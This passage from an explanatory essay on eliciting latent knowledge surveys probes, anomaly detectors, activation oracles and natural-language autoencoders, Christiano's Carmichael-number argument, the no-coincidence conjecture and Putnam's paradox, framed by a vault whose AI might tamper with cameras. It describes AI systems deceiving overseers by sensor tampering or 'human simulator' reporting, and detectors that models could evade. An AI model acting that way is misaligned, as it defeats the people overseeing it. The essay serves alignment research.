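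The technique that did best on the stories used a probe for tampering instead of profit. The probe was trained to recognize cases in which only some measurements looked good, on the theory that these were failed attempts at tampering, and then applied to cases in which all the measurements looked good. This relies on tampering sometimes failing partway, as does the Alignment Research Center's idea of removing parts of a plan to see whether the cameras still agree.

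Two of the datasets contain no cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind. In one of these, the task is to judge whether a function is correct from its code and some tests. A fake positive might be a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first, which passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Of the four datasets, this is the closest to a problem that programmers actually have. On this dataset, no technique significantly narrowed the gap to a probe trained on the true labels, and the simple baselines did better than the specialized methods. But the model wasn't very good at predicting the test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit.

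Even a perfect score on the vault programs wouldn't show that a probe was a direct translator, because the test set leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but someone has tampered with the measurements. A readout that tracks the diamond and one that tracks tampering would disagree on exactly those programs. Roger and colleagues left them out because either readout would remove an AI's incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for an owner who only wants to reject bad plans.

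### Detectors and the name in the prompt

Mallen and colleagues also used the quirky models to test the fourth view, on which developers flag unusual processing without deciding what it means. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at all layers into one list of numbers. They recorded how these lists usually varied for Alice's easy questions and flagged any question whose list lay far outside that range. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

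EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score based only on whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". The group therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. It trained detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with other names. The same kind of detector then did significantly worse, even though a good detector's output should not depend on the name.

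Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on the harder version, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors scored each question without having been given any test questions beforehand. Others were first given the whole test set, without labels showing which questions were Bob's. For Mistral, the best detector without prior access to the test set averaged 0.87, and the best with access averaged 0.94. For Llama, a detector with access averaged only 0.79. The vault's owner needs a detector that works without prior access, because a single successful theft is enough to cause the loss.

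The scores behind these averages varied by task. On Mistral, a simple measure of how far the model's internal states on a question lay from its usual ones scored at least 0.988 on most of the question sets, including all the arithmetic ones, but did poorly on science questions, the sentiment of reviews and whether one sentence implies another. On Llama, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task. Switching detectors seldom helped much, because a question set that was hard for one was usually hard for the rest.

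The detector failed on the science questions, where the correct answer happened to be "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones. It had been trained only on Alice's easy questions, so her hard ones also registered as anomalous, which probably made Bob's difficult to distinguish from them. This is a small version of the problem with the ingenious defense, which is also new but harmless.

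A more encouraging result comes from the many questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, so the model says the same thing for both characters. On Mistral, the best detector that could look through the test set still scored 0.93 on these questions, compared with 0.96 on those where the answers differ. It couldn't have done this just by spotting mistakes. It may have detected that the model reached the same answer in a different way, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do, although some trace shared by the Bob-like names could produce the same result.

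These experiments test the idea that unusual mechanisms produce statistically unusual states. That idea is simpler than Christiano's procedure with its threshold *ε*, which the experiments don't test because none of these detectors searches for an explanation of the model's behavior. EleutherAI also tried the simpler idea on images subtly altered to fool a classifier. A detector picked them out with an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance on one designed to resist such images.

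### Truth directions and the word "not"

If a network represents truth along some direction, a probe that finds this direction using one kind of sentence should also work on other kinds. Negation is a good test of this. In statements such as "Paris is in France", truth coincides with a simpler property, whether the city and the country belong together. In "Paris is not in France", they still belong together, but the sentence is false.

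Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. On the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes, and argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

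Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. But the probes' results clearly depended on what the model had learned, since on one topic they scored 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 with a copy with random weights. Probes on the trained model also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or", and from plain statements to answers to questions.

This evidence helps rule out a shortcut like "these two words go together", but not the human simulator. People know which country Paris is in, so "true" and "what a well-informed person would believe" have the same value for every sentence in such a test, whether plain, negated or part of a longer statement. A direction that represented informed human opinion could pass all of these tests.

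### Oracles that answer in words

A probe gives one number in answer to a single question, while an activation oracle takes any question in English, so it is more like the reporter in the vault story. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples covering three tasks: answering questions about another model's instructions, answering yes/no questions about a text that model had read, and filling in the words just before or after the point in the text where an internal state came from.

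They then tested the oracles on models that had learned information the prompt didn't mention. One set of models had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had to identify, for example, that person's favorite food. On three openly available models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. On the secret-word test, accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states.

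The answers were nowhere in the text, so the oracles must have read something from the states. But they missed most of what they could have read, since the openly available models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the fictional people when asked directly. The oracles also answered with or without good grounds, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

When the answer can be worked out from the text, a correct reply is much weaker evidence. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compared an earlier trained readout with an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text, using general-knowledge questions such as what a country's currency is. With Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the text-only copy was right 68% of the time and the readout 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct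 the text from the internal states. For most types of question, a model that read only the reconstruction did about as well as the readout. When they arranged for the readout to know things that the network under study did not, it often answered from its own knowledge.

The human simulator therefore has two practical counterparts. A reporter can recover the text and reason from it, or it can ignore the network and answer from what it has already learned. Either one will look like a translator as long as the network, the text and the reporter's earlier learning all lead to the same answer.

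### The same words with a different state behind them

The best way to separate these possibilities is to hold the text fixed and change the state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, did this with math problems given to Qwen3 32B. Each problem had a complete version and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers searched the model's written reasoning for phrases that could appear in either case, like "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the model's states at these phrases and asked whether information was missing.

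The words were identical in both versions but the model's situation was different, just as the vault footage is the same whether the diamond is real or a perfect replica. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, it reported that something was. A human simulator would behave much like this, but so would an honest translator if the states behind those phrases didn't encode the difference.

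The model often writes "Wait" and starts to reconsider, and another experiment tested whether the oracle could identify why. The researchers took cases where the oracle had answered correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, leaving the words at the point of reading unchanged. In one case, the original reasoning checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited reasoning checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" came just before the point where it was reading. In 15 edited examples, every correct change of answer repeated a keyword from the nearby text.

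The oracles also did badly when the text offered no help. When asked to predict the result of a calculation before the model had written it, the oracle repeatedly produced 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. On political topics that Chinese models avoid, an oracle that received no internal states sometimes revealed more than one that did, presumably because it was made from the same model and contained the same information. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every future evaluation include a test without internal states.

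The oracle had some successes. It picked up the change when the researchers pushed the model's states toward the concept of a pirate, even though the push was too weak for another model to detect any change in the text. It also scored 45% at guessing the preceding words, a task close to what it had trained on, while a text-only model scored 19.5%.

### Better oracles and a missing reference point

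Some of these failures may come from poor training or poor scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained new oracles on questions about what a model would write later in its reasoning. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the model's internal state. This training and some technical changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

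They also found that an older oracle tended to answer "no" to every question. On a test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user, the oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But "no" had a smaller lead over "yes" when "yes" was correct, and using the size of that lead to separate the two cases gave an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle's outputs therefore contained relevant information that its answers didn't reflect. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this bias toward "no" largely explains the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier team's figure of 0.60 on such a test was already an AUROC, although it came from only 20 prompts.

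Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. This simple version of flagging disagreement works against random guesses, but ten replies from one oracle will probably share any systematic mistake.

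An oracle can also fail to report a quirk in the model it trained on. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues gave small language models a harmless quirk, either a fondness for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. In earlier tests, the oracle had trained on a normal model and was then used on a quirky one. When the oracle instead trained on a model that already had the quirk, it rarely reported that quirk in any model of the same family, but it detected the other quirk about as well as an oracle trained on a normal model.

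They suggest that the oracle learns to ignore the quirk because every training example contains it and no training answer mentions it. The same could happen in the vault, because a reporter has to learn from the predictor it will explain, and there may be no earlier version of that predictor without the unwanted feature. If the predictor represented viewers' beliefs or tampering in some form throughout training, a reporter might learn to ignore that feature too.

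### Two descriptions with nearly equal scores

A newer kind of readout needs no questions and answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information, but it could still be false.

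*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tests this by training two such systems on the same network, Qwen2.5-7B. Both start by imitating Claude's descriptions of short texts. Claude described the texts as well as it could for the first system and was instructed to make every statement false for the second. Further training then optimized how much of the variation in the original states each system's rebuilt states accounted for. The first system reached 70% and the second 68%.

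Another model judged 7.6% of the first system's claims to be true of the text, and only 0.7% of the second's. Training removes material that carries no information. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement can carry information if it varies regularly with the input, as in a code. Both systems also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which alone may account for much of the score.

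This directly shows that one network can have two readouts that fit nearly equally well but differ greatly in content. However, the systems disagree even on ordinary text, so people can tell which is worse by comparing the descriptions with the text. In the vault example, both readouts would sound sensible until the scene that mattered. Being true of the text is also slightly different from being true of what the network represents, which nobody could check.

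### Training the model to answer for a better judge

Developers could also change the model instead of reading it as it is, as Harris and colleagues do by training with descriptions of evaluators. In their arithmetic experiment, this more than halved agreement with wrong answers, though it failed in three of nine runs. A control model trained with shuffled descriptions agreed with 47.6% of wrong answers, about as many as a model trained without descriptions, so the content of the descriptions mattered and not just the extra text. In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers with the slant labeled, then asked it for unbiased ones. Another model judged 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, which had no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.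 These results show that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a better judge than any it has trained with, but they don't show what a fixed predictor's states mean, because the training changes the model.

### Known answers and planted mistakes

Researchers could grade the results of all these experiments only because they already knew the answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have measured progress on questions that human experts can't answer, so they used hard questions and Bob's rules as a substitute. Such tests can expose a reporter that copies Bob, the nearby text or the vault's sensors, but not one that simulates the best available labeler.

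The planted mistakes are also very simple. Bob's rule for addition takes one line to state, whereas a person's mistakes about a vault would come from a whole picture of how the world works. It isn't obvious which kind of mistake is harder to tell apart from the truth. The model has to learn Bob's rule during fine-tuning, but a model trained on a lot of human writing may already represent human opinion in a form that a probe could find as easily as it finds the truth.

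Erik Jenner, who has worked on detectors of this kind, warns that all benchmarks with known answers may be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to tell whether they are. He would look for methods that succeed on many benchmarks that are difficult in different ways, and would make the benchmarks harder than realistic cases by training models to evade the detectors. He also suggests using pairs of mechanisms that models have already learned without anyone planting one.

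Most of the models in these tests are small or several generations old. Mallen and colleagues recovered more of the truth from more capable models, and Bao and colleagues found more consistent truth directions in them, so current models might be easier to read. But current models can probably also predict more accurately what people would believe, and none of these experiments measures whether that makes the wrong readout easier to learn.

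## Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart in reasonable time

Interventions and mechanistic anomaly detection can separate safe plans from tampering only if the predictor handles the two differently in a way that a computer can detect in reasonable time. Christiano questioned this assumption in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), using an example from number theory in which one short calculation can give the same result for two very different reasons.

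### Fermat's test and the number 561

Checking every possible divisor of a number with hundreds of digits would take far too long, but a theorem of Pierre de Fermat gives a quick test for primes. A number *n* passes the test for a base *a*, a whole number chosen at random below *n*, if dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Repeated squaring makes this fast to check even when *n* is huge. Primes pass for every base, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

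But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every base. Take a base *a* that shares no factor with 561. By Fermat's theorem, *a*² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, *a*¹⁰ on division by 11, and *a*¹⁶ on division by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by all three primes, and therefore also on division by 561. Multiplying by *a* once more gives *a*⁵⁶¹, which leaves a remainder of *a*, so 561 passes. (If the base is a multiple of one of the three primes, then so is *a*⁵⁶¹, and the number still passes.)

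Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. A composite number *n* is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for every prime *p* that divides *n*. Christiano leaves out the first condition, but without it 9 would wrongly qualify. The only prime divisor of 9 is 3, and 2 divides 8, yet 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 9.

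Primes and Carmichael numbers both pass the test, but for different reasons. A prime *n* passes because its only prime divisor *p* is itself, so *p* − 1 equals *n* − 1. A Carmichael number passes because several unrelated divisions all happen to leave no remainder.

There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tried random numbers could easily conclude that numbers pass because they are prime. That mistake would cause trouble in a search for a passing number with some further property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. In an extreme case, the search might be for the smallest number above 11 that is divisible by 11 and passes for every base, which is 561.

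### How well the example matches the vault

In the vault, passing the test corresponds to a forecast in which the diamond looks safe. Primes correspond to plans that keep it safe, and Carmichael numbers correspond to plans that tamper with the camera. The search for a further property corresponds to the planner's search for plans that work. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that a predictor must represent tampering somehow to forecast its effects. Fermat's test casts doubt on this, because it gives the right result for 561 without representing the number's factors. If the predictor worked like that, it would have no variable for the diamond, so a direct translator would have nothing to read.

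Christiano calls this an extremely weird situation, in which the predictor in some sense doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But he doesn't think that makes it safe, because a planner could still use the predictor to find clever plans that do enormous harm.

The biggest difference from the vault is that other quick tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test looks for unusual square roots of 1. If *n* is prime, a number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* must itself leave a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, by 561 leaves 1 (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is not prime. Another quick test checks a version of Fermat's equation with an unknown *X*, (*a* + *X*)ⁿ = *a* + *X*ⁿ modulo *n*, which primes satisfy and other numbers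 generally don't.

Primality also has little internal structure, whereas a diamond has a position and a weight, and stealing it takes several steps in a certain order. A predictor that works through those steps would probably compute something different when the diamond is stolen than when it is safe. Christiano suggests that developers might be able to show that this kind of mechanical understanding rules out cases like Fermat's test, and then check whether their AI has it.

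### A test that exists and a test that developers can find

A reply to Christiano's post separates two demands. The first is that some efficient program can identify which mechanism the predictor used on any given input. The second is that some efficient procedure can produce that program from the predictor. Primality testing meets the first demand, but nobody knows a general procedure that would turn Fermat's test into the Rabin–Miller test. The vault's owner needs both demands met, because the owner has to find the program before using it.

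The history of primality testing suggests that the second demand is hard to meet. People knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when someone first found a quick test without false positives. A procedure that made this improvement automatically would have to discover something fundamental about primes without being given any facts about numbers.

In his answer, Christiano agreed that the second demand was too strong as stated, since somebody could scramble the predictor's program until no efficient procedure could interpret it. But if training can find a scrambled program, it can probably find the unscrambled version just as easily. He therefore proposed giving the procedure a hint, which must be roughly no harder to learn than the predictor. For Fermat's test, the hint might point to certain parts of the calculation and specify that they should be random. If the hint took fewer parameters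 to write down than Fermat's test, developers could hope to learn the better test about as quickly as the original. He had no such hint, but thought one might exist, particularly for the test with the unknown *X*.

### The 20% estimate and the fallback options

Christiano guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. The other 80% includes cases in which the general claim is false but some special feature of tampering makes it detectable, so 20% is not the chance that tampering is detectable.

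He had no example of a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method could efficiently tell apart, which supported the claim. But he considered this weak evidence, because a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, and counterexamples are hard to look for while nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

He also gave an example of structure that affects a result but stays hidden. Suppose some workers each need a different job. A table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number wherever the worker can do the job and 0 everywhere else. For two workers, the determinant of the table is *ad* − *bc*, and each product stands for one way to assign the jobs. For larger tables, a computer can calculate the determinant quickly without listing the assignments. A determinant other than 0 proves that a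 suitable assignment exists but doesn't identify it.

If no efficient test for tampering exists, other methods would fail along with anomaly detection. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano points out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex scenes would not help, because gradient descent can't learn a reporter that no efficient program can implement. A prior in favor of honest reporters would fail for the same reason. Interpretability would also fail, since no amount of understanding would yield a usable test.

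Christiano describes three fallback options. Developers could make the sensors so secure that tampering is harder than the task itself. They could get other AIs to help. They also wouldn't need a sensor that always detects tampering if they could settle disputes about whether a particular record might have been tampered with, and they could reject anything suspicious. But if a "reading" is just whatever ends up stored in a data center, an AI that took over could rewrite it afterwards. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on defenders staying stronger than the most capable AI systems.

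A more modest option is to make the sensors secure enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident. The predictor might still be unable to distinguish tampering from success, but whatever proposed the plan would have to aim at tampering, and developers might detect that. This could fail because a proposer, like a predictor, might succeed without distinguishing the two. However, the primality example doesn't easily carry over to proposers, so this may be a different problem.

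The last option is to define "knowledge" so that a dangerous AI counts as knowing that it is tampering, detect only tampering the AI knows about, and check that the AI understands its situation well enough. For example, developers could monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about the world, and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning.

### Whether explanations are as easy to find as models

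Mechanistic anomaly detection also needs an explanation of why the diamond usually looks safe, and that explanation must be specific enough to exclude tampering. Christiano hoped that finding one would take no more computation than training and running the predictor. If explanations had no more parameters than the networks they explain, a random search for the explanation would take no longer than a random search for the network. When training proceeds in small steps, the change to the explanation at each step would also have to be no larger than the change to the network.

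The Game of Life is a counterexample to this simple version. Its rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity in what people see might involve a pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if the simulated world is big enough for it to appear by chance, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation should also find it. Christiano found it plausible that something similar holds for any network, though he had neither a strong argument for this nor a counterexample.

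### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In 2025, Eric Neyman published a formal version of this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

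The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3*n* bits into another string of 3*n* bits in such a way that the input can always be recovered from the output. A circuit *C* has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program *V*, running in polynomial time, that receives *C* and a string of advice *π*, such that:

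- for every *C* with property *P*, some *π* of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no *π* makes *V* accept.

("Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size.) Property *P* is the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

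*(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)*

With *n* = 30, about a billion inputs should hit the target, so a circuit where none does probably has some structure that prevents it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property *P*, because an input ending in 30 zeros gives an output ending in 30 ones. The advice would describe that structure.

The 99% allows *V* to make some errors. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ different endings then matter, and the chance that none hits the target is about 1/*e*, or 37%. Some of these circuits will therefore have property *P* by luck, and *V* has to accept them. *V* can also accept those without *P*, because circuits of this kind are a tiny share of the total.

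If *V* had to reject every circuit without property *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Any circuit with *n* input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves three blocks *x*, *y* and *z* unchanged if the original outputs 1 on *x*, and flips every bit of *z* if it outputs 0. The new circuit has property *P* exactly when the original never outputs 1. (A footnote in Neyman's post has this backwards.) A perfect *V* would therefore give a short, checkable proof for every circuit that never outputs 1.

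### Evidence and objections

The Center formulated the conjecture in 2023, and the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in it as at least partly "load-bearing" for the Center's research. In the comments there, the conjecture's defenders report that when they looked at small circuits with property *P*, the reason the circuits had it was immediately obvious. They had also proved a similar statement about graphs with far too many triangles, but they could do so only because graphs turned out to be too simple a setting. They admit that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

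One commenter objected that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. For example, a program may stop after exactly 100 steps, with no shorter explanation than running it. The reply was that some coincidences are bound to happen when there are enough chances for them. If 10 bits are enough to pick out a case, there are 1,024 cases. If each has a 1% chance of having some property, about ten will have it, and nobody should expect a reason for those ten. But property *P* is so unlikely that chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit. With *n* = 30, a random circuit of the kind Neyman describes takes less than a million bits to specify, so there are fewer than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, and each has a chance of roughly 2⁻¹'⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of having *P*.

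*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions, so that a striking regularity would be surprising. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its total input. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that outputs on different inputs become nearly independent with depth if and only if this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

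The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, doesn't meet this condition. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, and the correlation keeps rising toward 1 as the network gets deeper. The outputs of tanh average zero, so the correlation shrinks toward 0 instead. ReLU also meets the condition if a constant of about 0.4 is subtracted from every output.

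Dunbar and Aaronson then conjecture that a checker like *V* exists for random tanh networks with *n* inputs, each 1 or −1, and *n* outputs. The property it checks is that no input makes every output negative. As written, this property is too common to be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of making every output negative, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks should have the property by luck. No checker could accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Applying the property to only half of the outputs would fix this, since the chance that a random network has it would fall to about *e*^(−2^(*n*/2)).

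The Alignment Research Center's newer work on estimating a network's average output includes a version that also requires explanations to be findable. For any training procedure, there must be an explaining procedure that observes the training, takes about as long, and produces an explanation that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling. Unlike *V*, the estimator may accept the explanation without proof. If training tried many random networks and kept an unusually unlucky one, the explaining procedure could report this, but the Center notes that it might have no short way to prove it.

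A recent counterexample disproved a general claim of this kind. The Center had conjectured that its mechanistic estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. After *t* samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*t*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The Center conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always keeps the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve this for several kinds of problem, but also a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The counterexample doesn't rule out the original goal of matching sampling.

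### What a proof or a refutation would change

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not give the vault's owner a test for tampering. It would show that short, checkable advice exists for one kind of regularity, but not that anyone could find it. Even with an explanation of why the diamond usually looks safe, the owner would still have to work out whether it applied to a particular scene. But Dunbar and Aaronson would take a proof as evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, which would make it more reasonable to keep looking for a test.

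If the conjecture is false, they think circuits that nobody can make sense of may be common and may exist inside AI models. Neyman writes that a refutation might cause the Center to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction, unless the conjecture failed only because of a flaw in its wording. Even if the conjecture is false, a predictor trained on vaults might not contain such a circuit, or might contain one unrelated to the diamond.

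A function with two clearly different mechanisms and provably no efficient way to tell them apart would be more directly damaging, because it would rule out a general method that relies only on the mechanisms being different. In that case, Christiano planned to look for a more specific feature that distinguishes tampering from success.

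## Whether there is a fact about which explanation is right

A search for the direct translator assumes that some pattern in the predictor really stands for the diamond. If nothing determines what the pattern stands for, there is no right explanation for an experiment to find. Several philosophers have argued something similar about human language.

### Rabbits and their parts

In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language from its speakers' behavior alone. The speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and could do so in a way that fits one of these other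 readings. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats Quine's approach as the first of several behaviorist programs for interpreting people.

Quine's alternatives are even harder to separate than the diamond and its image on camera. A thief can take the diamond and leave the image, but a rabbit can't be taken without its undetached parts. For the same reason, the difference between Quine's alternatives matters little to the vault's owner. If a reporter's word "diamond" meant "undetached diamond parts", it would still report them gone after a theft.

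### Putnam's argument with three objects

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument is a more serious challenge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* traces it to a 1978 book of his and two later works. In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a group of objects to each predicate. A sentence such as "The diamond is in the vault" is true if the object assigned to "the diamond" belongs to the group assigned to "is in the vault".

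Suppose there are only three objects: a diamond, a glass replica and a camera. The diamond and the camera are in the vault, and the replica is in a thief's workshop. We can shift every name by one place, so that "the diamond" names the replica, "the replica" names the camera, and "the camera" names the diamond. If we shift the predicate in the same way, "is in the vault" applies to the replica and the diamond.

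| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation | Result on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The diamond is in the vault" | Diamond belongs to {diamond, camera} | Replica belongs to {replica, diamond} | true |
| "The replica is in the vault" | Replica belongs to {diamond, camera} | Camera belongs to {replica, diamond} | false |
| "The camera is in the vault" | Camera belongs to {diamond, camera} | Diamond belongs to {replica, diamond} | true |

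Three objects have 3! = 6 orderings, and each gives an interpretation on which the same sentences are true. Ten objects have more than 3.6 million. If the same shift applies in every scene, the answers are never wrong. Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for the replica. On the usual interpretation, "is in the vault" now applies to the replica and the camera. On the shifted interpretation, it applies to the camera and the diamond, while "the diamond" names the replica. "The diamond is in the vault" is therefore false on both interpretations.

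The trouble comes from interpretations that someone chooses to fit a mistaken theory. After the same theft, a fooled viewer believes that the diamond and the camera are in the vault and that the replica isn't. On the usual interpretation, the beliefs about the diamond and the replica are false. If "the diamond" and "the replica" swap referents, all three beliefs are true. The viewer may also believe that the diamond is made of carbon, which is false of the glass replica, but we can also reinterpret "made of carbon" to apply to a group of things that includes the replica.

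Lewis (1984) sums up the result in *Putnam's Paradox* by saying that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, if the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it. Putnam added that the only thing tying words to objects is people's intention to refer in a way that makes their theory true. If so, a theory that passes every possible test cannot be false. Lewis points out that this reasoning, as it stands, would protect any consistent theory, however poor.

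### Cheap truth in a reporter

The argument carries over to reporters. A reporter could use a dictionary to match words with patterns in the predictor, and answer yes whenever a sentence is true under that dictionary. It would never distort what it finds. But human answers are the only feedback in training, and the predictor provides no signal when a word is mistranslated, so training will favor any dictionary that makes those answers true. A large predictor has so many patterns that some dictionary will probably fit whatever answers humans give.

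In an extreme version, the reporter would choose a new interpretation of its words for every scene. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation. The reporter could therefore look for an interpretation that makes a fooled viewer's answers true, and give those answers. It would make the same mistakes as a human simulator, but every answer would be true under its chosen interpretation. Developers who excluded reporters that imitate people would still have to specify which interpretation they intended.

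This shows that bad dictionaries exist, but not that training would find them. A reporter that must use one fixed dictionary for all scenes has much less freedom, and each new label can rule out more dictionaries. On the two-bit predictor, if the dictionary must match "the diamond is there" with a single number, that number can only be *d* or *s*, so the choice is again between the translator and the simulator.

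### Lewis's reply

Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and looked for what else ties words to things. Many philosophers would suggest causation, since diamonds have helped cause people's use of "diamond". Putnam replied to all such suggestions that they are just more theory. The sentences of a causal theory of reference are as easy to make true as any others, because "cause" also needs an interpretation.

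Lewis replies that this confuses the constraint with a description of it. The constraint is that "diamond" must actually have the right causal connection to diamonds. Making the sentence "diamonds cause uses of 'diamond'" true on some interpretation doesn't satisfy it. He admits that a skeptic can keep asking how the words of each reply got their meaning, and that nobody can win an argument under those rules, but he denies that failing to win the argument makes the reply false.

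Lewis prefers to constrain the referents. Most groups of objects are arbitrary, but a few reflect real similarities, and those are more eligible to be what a word means. A thing made up of some coffee, a sparrow and a left shoe is a poor candidate. For Lewis, a candidate is more eligible the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents against making people's beliefs true. An arbitrary group can still be the correct referent if there is good reason for it, which is how "grue" can be a word.

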